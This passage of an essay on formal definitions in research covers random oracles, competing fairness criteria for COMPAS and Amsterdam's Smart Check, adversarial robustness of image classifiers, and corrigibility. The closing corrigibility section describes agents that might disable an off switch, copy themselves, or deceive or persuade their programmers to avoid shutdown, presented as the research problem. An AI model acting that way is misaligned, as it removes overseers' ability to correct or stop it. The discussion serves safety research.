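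Ran Canetti, Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed that the last step can make a secure protocol insecure. Their protocol is secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. Roughly, the protocol reveals its secret to anyone who sends it a short program that predicts the oracle's answers. No such program exists for a random oracle, but once the designer has chosen a hash function, the attacker can send that function's code.

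This protocol is contrived, and nobody would build it. Goldreich says that Koblitz and Menezes find such examples encouraging because they assume researchers looked for a natural one and failed. He replies that researchers may not have looked, and cites himself as an example. He adds that what seems contrived in one setting may be natural in another, as happened with chosen-ciphertext attacks.

Goldreich accepts the random oracle as a sanity check, but he thinks cryptographers should abolish it because so many people mistake it for real evidence of security. Rogaway replies to critics of the method that a proof with a random oracle is still a proof, and that the standard model, which has no random oracle, is unrealistic too. The attacks on SSH and OCB2 support his second point, because the proofs for those schemes didn't use random oracles. But the attacks are not evidence that replacing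 a random oracle with a hash function is safe, and proofs that use random oracles give no general reason to think it is.

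## What if one word names several goals? Formal fairness criteria

Cryptographers argued about models and proofs, but they mostly agreed that an eavesdropper shouldn't learn the message. People who want an algorithm to be fair may want different things, and they don't always notice until someone writes the definitions down. This happened in a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, software that many American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Each side cited a true statistic, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether the software was biased.

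ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. The scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as higher risk. It then checked which defendants the police had arrested again within two years. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants who didn't reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who didn't. Among defendants who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of black defendants.

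Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered that a rating meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Of the people COMPAS rated higher risk, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants reoffended. ProPublica replied that this might serve judges well but looked very different to a defendant whom the software had wrongly classified as a future criminal.

ProPublica's dataset mistakenly included too many reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction affects the percentages Northpointe relied on but barely changes the error rates ProPublica objected to, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

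### Four criteria

Suppose a score flags some people as high risk. Researchers commonly use four criteria to judge whether it treats two groups fairly:

- Demographic parity: it flags the same share of each group.
- Equalized odds: it has the same false positive rate in each group (the share of people who don't reoffend that it flags) and the same false negative rate (the share of people who do reoffend that it misses).
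- Predictive parity: of the people it flags, the same share reoffend in each group. This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV.
- Calibration: people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to.

ProPublica's counts give these figures for COMPAS:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
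| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS clearly fails demographic parity and equalized odds but comes close to predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that it was also approximately calibrated.

A score can have calibration or predictive parity without the other, though the two sound almost identical. Suppose a calibrated score flags people with either a 60% or a 90% chance of reoffending. Its PPV is 70% for a group in which two thirds of the flagged people are at 60%, and 80% for a group in which two thirds are at 90%.

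### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe could not have satisfied ProPublica by improving the software a little. Take a group of $N$ people in which a fraction $p$, the base rate, reoffend. The score correctly flags $Np(1-\text{FNR})$ of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each person it flags correctly, it flags $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ people wrongly. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the $N(1-p)$ people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

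$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the false negative rate is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend and the score flags 350 of them. Those 350 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it also flags about 233 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, or 47%. In the group with a base rate of 0.2, it flags 140 of the 200 reoffenders and about 93 of the other 800 people, or 12%. A person who won't reoffend is therefore about four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though a flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either group.

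Equalizing the false positive rates while keeping predictive parity would mean missing far more reoffenders in one group. Chouldechova calculated that for COMPAS, the false negative rate for black defendants would have to rise from 28% to around 70%. The alternative is to give up predictive parity. With the white defendants' error rates for both groups, the formula gives a PPV of about 70% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same rating differently depending on the defendant's race.

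Keeping predictive parity has a drawback too. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants longer sentences than low-risk ones. If the difference is a year, COMPAS's error rates imply that black defendants who wouldn't have reoffended serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants who wouldn't have. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap in false positives. Among people who didn't reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge.

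*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar theorem about the scores themselves, without a cutoff. It considers three conditions. The score must be a correct probability within each group, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 reoffend. Reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who don't reoffend. All three conditions can hold only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

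The proof needs only a little algebra. Let $y$ be the average score of people who reoffend and $x$ the average score of people who don't. A group's average score must equal its base rate, because the scores are correct probabilities, so

$$p = p\,y + (1-p)\,x, \quad \text{or} \quad (1-p)\,x = p\,(1-y).$$

Both groups have the same $x$ and $y$. If their base rates are 0.5 and 0.2, then $x$ must equal both $1-y$ and a quarter of $1-y$. This is possible only if $x$ is 0 and $y$ is 1, which means the score is always right.

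If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score trivially satisfies the criteria. Kleinberg and his colleagues also point out that their theorem applies just as much to a panel of people who estimate risks as to a computer.

No finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair, as Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem*. This limits one response to the theorems above, which is to check as many criteria as possible. They treat each criterion as a comparison between the two groups' averages of some quantity. Suppose we check only that the average score is the same. Everyone in one group might score 5, while half the other group scores 2 and the other half 8. The averages match, but a cutoff of 7 flags half of the second group and nobody in the first. Two groups can also have the same average and spread of scores and still differ, so adding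 a criterion about spread isn't enough. If the groups' data differ at all, some criterion not on the list fails, even if the base rates are equal.

The theorem depends on a very demanding idea of fairness, in which any difference between the groups' data counts against the model. For example, if the only remaining difference were that one group tended to apply on Tuesdays, the model would violate a criterion about the day of application, which few people would care about. Smola and Smola also show that, under certain assumptions, satisfying a larger number of well-chosen criteria reduces the largest difference that could remain, so passing a checklist of criteria can be useful evidence of fairness, though it doesn't guarantee it.

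### Did the definitions fail?

These definitions can seem to have failed, because the same score can be fair to a defendant by one criterion and unfair by another. Cryptographers found that three very different definitions of a private message were equivalent, but these definitions of fairness turned out to be incompatible. The debate has been unresolved for sixty years. Smola and Smola note that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests, and showed that they couldn't all hold together.

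But the definitions also showed that people disagreed about what "fair" meant. Northpointe's statistic is useful to a judge who wants to know how likely a defendant with a certain rating is to reoffend. ProPublica's is useful to a defendant who wants to know how likely people like him are to get a bad rating if they stay out of trouble. Both are reasonable questions. Before the theorems, someone could have thought that a better version of COMPAS would satisfy everybody, and could reasonably have spent years trying to build one.

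In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) go further and argue that researchers should keep the conflicting measures and aim to do reasonably well on all of them. Each measure represents what some people mean by fairness, so removing it removes their view from the evaluation. They also think that conflicting measures make a model harder to over-optimize for any single number. This is plausible, but a court still has to decide whom to release, and it can't tell from a list of conflicting measures how much each one should count. Kleinberg and his colleagues deliberately made no recommendation about this.

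As a group, the fairness criteria seem to have done their job as definitions. That defence is less convincing for any single criterion that someone adopts as the meaning of fairness. Chouldechova warned against adopting one this way in her paper proving the conflict, writing that fairness is a social and ethical concept, "not a statistical one".

### How much the conflict matters

The theorems rule out exact equality, which hardly anyone needs. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) allowed small differences between groups and found many models that approximately met supposedly incompatible criteria. Dai and Xiao report testing this on 18 real datasets. Chouldechova had already noticed that, with COMPAS, letting the PPVs differ slightly made a much wider range of error rates possible.

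However, Kleinberg and his colleagues proved that a score can nearly satisfy their three conditions only if the groups nearly have equal base rates or the score is nearly perfect. The same algebra as before makes these results easier to reconcile. Suppose a calibrated score is on average $s$ higher for reoffenders than for other people, in both groups. If we spread the unavoidable unfairness evenly, so that both averages are higher by $d$ in the group with the higher base rate, then

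$$d = (1-s)(p_1 - p_2).$$

With $s = 0.3$ and base rates 2 percentage points apart, the gap is only 1.4 points, which most people would probably accept. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the gap is 21 points. A small relaxation is therefore enough only when the groups' base rates are similar.

Sometimes people can avoid the conflict by applying the criteria to different things. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who require the scores to be calibrated but apply equal error rates only to the decisions people make with them. They worked out when both are possible. By Chouldechova's formula, predictive parity still can't hold as well if the base rates differ.

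The same paper describes a result by Jung and colleagues, who treat the rule as a way to reduce crime. They assume that people consider the rule when deciding whether to commit a crime, and that the evidence about a person is equally informative in both groups. The rule that minimizes crime then has equal error rates, even if nobody requires them. Under these assumptions, a designer whose real goal is to prevent crime might not face the dilemma.

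Enforcing a criterion on a real model has mixed results. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a tool that sets a different cutoff for each group after a model has finished training, using eight evaluations, including ones on criminal justice, lending and healthcare. The tool reduced the gap between groups' rates of positive predictions in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap was initially more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was initially less than 5 points.

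Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data. The five failures among the large disparities also reversed when Narla either ignored very small groups or chose the cutoffs using data the model hadn't trained on. They may therefore reflect how people measure disparity more than the criterion itself. People should probably leave a nearly fair model alone unless they have enough data to be sure the remaining gap is real.

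### What the criteria leave out

All of these results take as given a score, an outcome and two groups. Selbst and colleagues described five traps that people fall into when they separate a technical problem from its social setting. Their work influenced Green and Viljoen's criticism of algorithmic formalism.

The framing trap is modeling only part of the system, for example by checking whether a risk score is fair but not what judges do with it. The portability trap is reusing a solution in a setting it doesn't suit. A criterion that makes sense for hiring, where a positive prediction gets someone a job, may make little sense for bail, where it keeps someone in jail. The formalism trap is treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness, when people also care about procedure and whether they can contest a decision. The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes how people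 behave. The solutionism trap is assuming that the solution must be technical.

Jacobs and Wallach identified a problem that arises before researchers apply any of the criteria. Nobody can observe a defendant's risk of reoffending directly, so researchers have to infer it from something they can count. As *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the argument, choosing what to predict and what to count as success involves contested assumptions about values.

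ProPublica and Chouldechova used arrests to measure reoffending in their analyses of COMPAS. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so. Suppose 40% of each group reoffend, but the police catch three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The measured base rates are then 30% and 20%. Although both groups reoffend at the same rate, the difference in policing will make the fairness criteria conflict in the data. A score could satisfy any of the criteria on these data and still be unfair.

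McConvey and colleagues found a similar problem in software that predicts which college students will drop out. They tested six ways of adjusting such predictions on 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. The adjustments moved mistakes from one group of students to another but didn't consistently reduce them. Two of the methods needed to know which groups were disadvantaged, and the researchers' implementations decided this by group size, so they gave extra help to some groups that were already doing well. McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when the numbers on an institution's dashboard converge but the mistakes that affect students stay the same or get worse.

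### Smart Check

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications officials should investigate for mistakes or fraud. Similar systems had caused scandals in the Netherlands. In one, the national government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

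Amsterdam therefore took unusual care. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city consulted experts, chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, and left out gender, nationality and age. Smart Check used 15 other facts, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city also gave journalists the model and let them design tests, which it ran on the confidential data.

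The city chose to equalize what it called the false positive share, the share of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. An investigator can demand bank statements or visit someone's home, and the city wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. It decided against equalizing the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people whose applications turn out to be fine, because it thought this measured efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups.

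Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model on several measures:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. When the city ran the same check on its caseworkers, it found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

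The team tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Suppose that 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data had deserved an investigation. If each of those 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of those 60 as 0.83, both groups contribute 50. Counting each of the other Western applicants as 0.83 and each of the other non-Western applicants as 1.25 makes the groups equally risky in the data, so the model is less likely to use other facts as a substitute for nationality. In testing, Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same false positive share, and the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

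The theorems rule out perfect scores on all the measures at once, but a model that starts out bad on several of them can sometimes improve on all of them. Lighthouse Reports overstates this result when it describes a mathematically guaranteed game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

The city then tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in a public register of algorithms. According to the entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. Neither was true in the pilot. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding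 applications that deserved an investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The project team wanted about another year to improve the model, but its manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" claim that it wasn't discriminating. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte.

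### How much of the failure was due to the definition

Smart Check flagged too many people, which the choice of fairness criterion doesn't explain. More than half of the applications in its training data had deserved an investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks this made the cutoff for flagging too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

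The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but the criterion probably wasn't the main cause of that either. The team had balanced the model on one set of applicants, which didn't guarantee balance on the next. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that even with perfectly clean data and a task that allows a fair and accurate rule, no learning method can guarantee equal performance for every group from a limited sample. Chance may also have contributed. If a model wrongly flags 88 of 800 women and 72 of 800 men, it wrongly flags women 22% more often, but a gap at least that large would occur nearly one time in five even if the model treated women and men identically. Chance is a less convincing explanation if the model flagged many more people than this.

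The criterion had a weakness that more data would not have fixed. The figures for the original model imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had done nothing to deserve an investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, it would have met the city's criterion exactly, but it would have flagged about 26% of the blameless Dutch applicants and 34% of the blameless non-Dutch ones. The city may have been willing to accept this gap, since no criterion avoids every such difference, but the phrase "equal burden" doesn't make the gap obvious.

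The outcome the city measured was also doubtful. "Worth investigating" was a judgement by caseworkers, and the city admitted that their labels were open to interpretation. If caseworkers were more suspicious of some applicants, equalizing mistakes measured against their labels would preserve that suspicion. The city also corrected only for nationality and never checked whether applicants had children, so it didn't discover the gap that Lighthouse Reports found.

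To the city's credit, its definition gave Smart Check a test it could fail. Amsterdam decided in advance what would count as unfair, measured it, and stopped when the result was bad. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Amsterdam also learned that its caseworkers were biased, but then went back to relying on them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this difficult to accept, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process.

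In March 2022, before anyone had seen a result, the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, told the city to abandon the project. It argued that screening everybody was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Meeting the city's criterion perfectly would not have resolved this objection. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

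## Can a definition hold a field to the wrong problem? Robustness to small changes in images

Unlike fairness researchers, who have several definitions to argue over, researchers who try to stop attackers from fooling image classifiers have mostly used one for about a decade. They kept using it even though critics explained in 2018 why it doesn't fit the security problem that many of these researchers say they are working on. Their field is therefore a good test of whether a definition can keep researchers working on the wrong problem.

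The work began when Christian Szegedy and his colleagues took photographs that a neural network classified correctly, changed them too slightly for a person to notice, and found that the network then mislabeled them. Researchers call an image designed to fool a classifier an adversarial example. Neural networks help steer cars and recognize faces, so an attacker could have good reasons to make adversarial examples.

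Ideally, a classifier would correctly label every image that people can. But testing this would require knowing how people would label every possible image. Researchers instead required the label to stay the same whenever an image changes by no more than a small distance, a condition that a computer can check without human judgments.

### Measuring a small change

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers from 0 to 255. CIFAR-10, the most popular test, contains small pictures of ten kinds of things, such as cats and trucks, each stored as 3,072 numbers. The usual distance between two images is the largest change in any one number. If only one pixel changes, from (100, 150, 200) to (108, 142, 200), its numbers change by 8, 8 and 0, so the distance is 8, or 8/255 of the full range. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8 gives the same distance, while changing a single number by 9 gives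 a larger one.

A classifier $f$ is robust at an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ if

$$f(x + \delta) = y \quad \text{for every change } \delta \text{ with } \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images at which it is robust. The usual limit $\varepsilon$ for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which allows each number in an image to take up to 17 values, so one image can have about $10^{3780}$ allowed versions. Researchers can't try them all, so they run several strong attacks and count the classifier as robust at an image if every attack fails. Published scores may therefore be too high.

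Such small changes may matter because a network behaves partly like a weighted sum. Suppose the score for "cat" is the sum of the image's 3,072 numbers, each multiplied by either 0.01 or −0.01. If we randomly raise or lower every number by 8, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 4. An attacker who knows the weights can choose whether to raise or lower each number so that every change moves the score in the same direction, by a total of about 246.

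Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the condition into a training problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's internal settings, and the loss $L$ is high when the network does badly on an image. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that raises the loss the most. The outer part is the defender's problem of finding settings that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

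The inner part is too hard to solve exactly, so the computer approximates it in small steps. For each number in the image, it works out whether raising or lowering the number would increase the loss, and moves it by, say, 2 in that direction. No number can end up more than 8 from where it started, so if one that started at 100 reaches 110, the computer puts it back to 108. After about ten steps, the network trains on the altered image with the original label, a method called adversarial training.

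Mądry and his colleagues trained networks that, under attack, correctly classified 89% of images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% from CIFAR-10. They compared their attacker, who can only use the slope of the loss, with cryptography's attacker, who has limited computing time. They called this robustness a stepping stone, and better measures of how similar two images look an important direction for future research.

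### What researchers gained

The definition made it much easier to expose bad defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making the gradient of the loss useless to an attacker. Athalye and his colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially.

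Such a defence might, for example, round every number in the image to the nearest multiple of 16. Raising a number from 100 to 101 then changes nothing, so an attack that follows the slope gets stuck and the defence seems to work. But the network behind the rounding is as easy to fool as before. The attacker can calculate the slope as if the rounding weren't there and use it to find a change that survives the rounding.

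On their own, the six defences had accuracies of between 0% and 9% under the new attacks. Mądry's method, which didn't hide the slope, still got 47%. Athalye and colleagues kept to the limits each defence's designers had chosen, so the designers couldn't say the attacks were unfair. Rogaway did much the same to the NSA's encryption scheme.

The definition also made certified defences possible. These come with a proof that no attack limited to the allowed changes can alter the classifier's label for a particular image. *RobustBench* maintains a public leaderboard that tests other defences against a common set of attacks.

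*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 adversarially trained models on this leaderboard. The best CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, up almost 30 percentage points since 2017. On ImageNet, which has larger and more varied pictures, the models average 46.7% even with half the usual limit on changes to the image. Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The best one for CIFAR-10 gets 93.6% right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Part of that gap is due to differences in design, but robust models still do about 8 percentage points worse on average than ordinary models with the same or a similar design.

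A clear definition didn't guarantee careful testing. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), other researchers quickly found that the tests of most proposed defences were wrong or incomplete. Proving a classifier robust can take an impractical amount of computing, and when an attack fails because it is weak, researchers can easily conclude that the defence is strong.

### Attackers who ignore the limit

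In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and their colleagues report that they couldn't find a convincing example of a real attacker who would have to make changes to an image too small for anyone to notice.

They did find plenty of other attackers. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the video or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers put up with it. Spammers design images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. This requires no knowledge of machine learning, and the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

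An attacker can also try unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. The defence has made the classifier easier to fool this way, since by Bunzel's figures it would take about 16 attempts on average against the best robust model and 200 against the best ordinary one.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much this matters, because an attacker can exploit a rare mistake again and again if it is easy to find. He suggested estimating how often attackers will turn up. Suppose they supply a fraction $q$ of the images, keep to the 8/255 limit, and always fool the ordinary model. The robust model then makes fewer mistakes overall if

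$$75.28\,q > (99.5 - 93.6)(1-q),$$

or when $q$ is above about 7%. Few systems probably face that many attackers, though the robust model could be worth using at a lower rate if the attackers' successes do much more damage than ordinary mistakes. The calculation also assumes that attackers obey the limit, which is what Gilmer and his colleagues doubt.

They ignored the limit and attacked Mądry's digit classifier, which many people had failed to break within the limit. Changing only the background reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled it, usually within about six attempts. People could still read the digits in these images.

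### When a small change alters the right answer

The definition doesn't cover these attacks, so a classifier can satisfy it and still be easy to fool. A worse problem is that satisfying the definition can require a wrong answer, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

They used MNIST because it was the only set of images on which classifiers could withstand large changes. One limit in use let each pixel change by up to 0.4 of the full range, so a black pixel could rise to 40% brightness and a white one could fall to 60%. That is often enough to fade one stroke of a digit and faintly add another. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same grey square.

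The researchers used a computer to alter 100 images of digits within the 0.4 limit, and one of them altered another 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. For 37% of the computer's images and 88% of the handmade ones, at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit.

They then tested a certified classifier. Its designers had proved that it would give the correct label for 87% of test images after any change within this limit, where "correct" meant the label of the original image. On the computer's images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep the original label even if the change made a 3 look like a 5 to people.

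A smaller limit would prevent some of these mistakes, but no single limit is right. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but it changes some pixel values by almost the full range where black meets white. With a limit below 0.4, a classifier can meet the definition and still fail when the digit shifts. Raising the limit enough to cover the shift would require the classifier to ignore changes that produce a different digit.

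A better measure of distance between images might solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying images perfectly. A perfect measure would always put an image closer to others with the same correct label than to any with a different one. We could then classify a new image by copying the label of the nearest labelled example. Researchers who insisted on a fully faithful definition would therefore have to solve the original problem, classifying images correctly, before they could write the definition.

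The problem also appears on CIFAR-10, where researchers use a limit of 8/255, much smaller than 0.4. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report that attacks fooled their best classifier on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the altered versions and judged that 727 no longer fitted their labels, because they had either become ambiguous or clearly showed something else.

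The team estimated that human accuracy on the test is about 90%, assuming that people would read all the other images correctly. They had also predicted that classifiers would level off at around 90%, based on how scores rise with larger networks and more data. Even reaching that level with existing methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

The study was small, but it suggests that the definition is still mostly right at 8/255. People could read the other 1,902 images, so the classifier did fail on them. Leaving out the 727 bad images raises its score only from 73.7% to 79.5%. The mismatch will probably matter more as classifiers improve, because the changes that still fool them will increasingly alter what the picture shows. Someone who raised the score from 90% to 95% might mostly be teaching the network to disagree with people, which would be another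 example of Goodhart's law.

### A toy, or a simpler problem to solve first?

Researchers are still studying adversarial examples. Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on the subject had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A program at Waseda had found another 2,806 by September 2026. Many of these papers are about other kinds of attack, but the old definition is still in use. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) trains and tests its classifiers at the 8/255 limit. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% accuracy at the same limit for a classifier that makes some random choices, though it uses a different set of attacks from the main leaderboard's.

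Critics can argue that most of this effort went into a toy problem. By 2018 Goodfellow, who had helped to propose the problem, was reporting with Gilmer that the best defences simply trained models to score well on it, and that their robustness didn't seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that research on certified defences, which come with proofs of robustness, doesn't match what real security needs and may even harm it.

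Rando and colleagues agree that robustness to small changes in images is a toy problem, but they defend working on it. They think researchers who want to understand adversarial attacks should work on formal problems that they can study rigorously, and that those who can't solve these have little hope of solving the vaguer problems of language models. One of their examples is unlearning, which originally meant removing the influence of one training example, so that the model is indistinguishable from one that never saw it. This goal is precisely defined, and exact solutions exist. With language models, people want to remove all dangerous knowledge about biological weapons and keep the rest of biology. Nobody can draw an exact line between the two, so it is hard to tell whether a method has worked.

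Rando and his colleagues also consider the opposite view, that the field has matured and now works on real threats. On this view, researchers could have invented toy problems for language models but have mostly chosen not to. Rando and his colleagues reply that without a clear problem, researchers can't measure progress.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for their side. Salvatore and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with at least 90% confidence. They repeated this many times to estimate the variety of images that the network classifies as cats. By their measure, real pictures of one kind of thing vary in about 10 independent directions. The images that an ordinary network assigns to one class vary in about 3,060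 out of a possible 3,072, and many look like noise to people. Nearly any picture is therefore close to one that the network would classify as a cat.

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that those that accepted a narrower range of images as examples of each class had higher robust accuracy, though even the most robust accepted far too wide a range. This doesn't prove that the narrower range causes the robustness, but they could look for the connection only because they had a standard score for robustness. They call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for aligning AI with human values.

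The small-change problem therefore seems to have been useful for science but not very useful for security. It is roughly true that a classifier has to withstand small changes before it can be reliable, but that doesn't mean researchers should start there, since a method that works only on small changes may never lead to a reliable classifier. The definition suits papers that study small changes to learn how networks process images. "Lock-in" describes the papers that still present robustness to small changes as protection against real attackers.

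They probably continue because nobody has found an equally convenient replacement for the toy problem. Ignorance can't explain it, because one of the people who proposed the problem helped publish the criticism. Cryptographers who disliked asymptotic security could switch to concrete security and keep proving theorems. But realistic threat models would require different rules for a spam filter, a copyright filter and a car, so researchers would have no single score to compete on.

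## Do the formal conditions match the informal wish? Corrigibility

The pixel-change definition of robustness is easy to check but covers only part of what people want from an image classifier. Definitions of corrigibility have a similar problem. An agent is corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down. This is easy to arrange for a simple program that knows nothing about its off switch, but much harder for an agent that could disable the switch, copy itself to another computer, or talk people out of using it. Most goals give such an agent a reason to do these things, because it can't achieve much after it stops running.

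### The conditions from 2015

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term and gave four informal conditions. A corrigible agent:

- tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps;
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers;
- preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

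They didn't try to formalize all of this. They considered a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and looked for a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it. The function should:

1. make the agent shut down if someone presses the button;
2. give it no reason to prevent this;
3. give it no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to;
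4. make it build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise have it pursue its normal goal.

This list leaves out most of the informal conditions on honesty and repairs. Soares and colleagues called the button a toy model and thought it quite likely that the eventual theory of corrigibility would look nothing like theirs.

"Corrigibility" rejects the obvious solution of penalizing the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. An agent that still had a reason to mislead its programmers would look for ways to do so that didn't meet the formal definition of deception. The paper compares such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. It seeks instead an agent with no reason to resist.

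### Utility indifference

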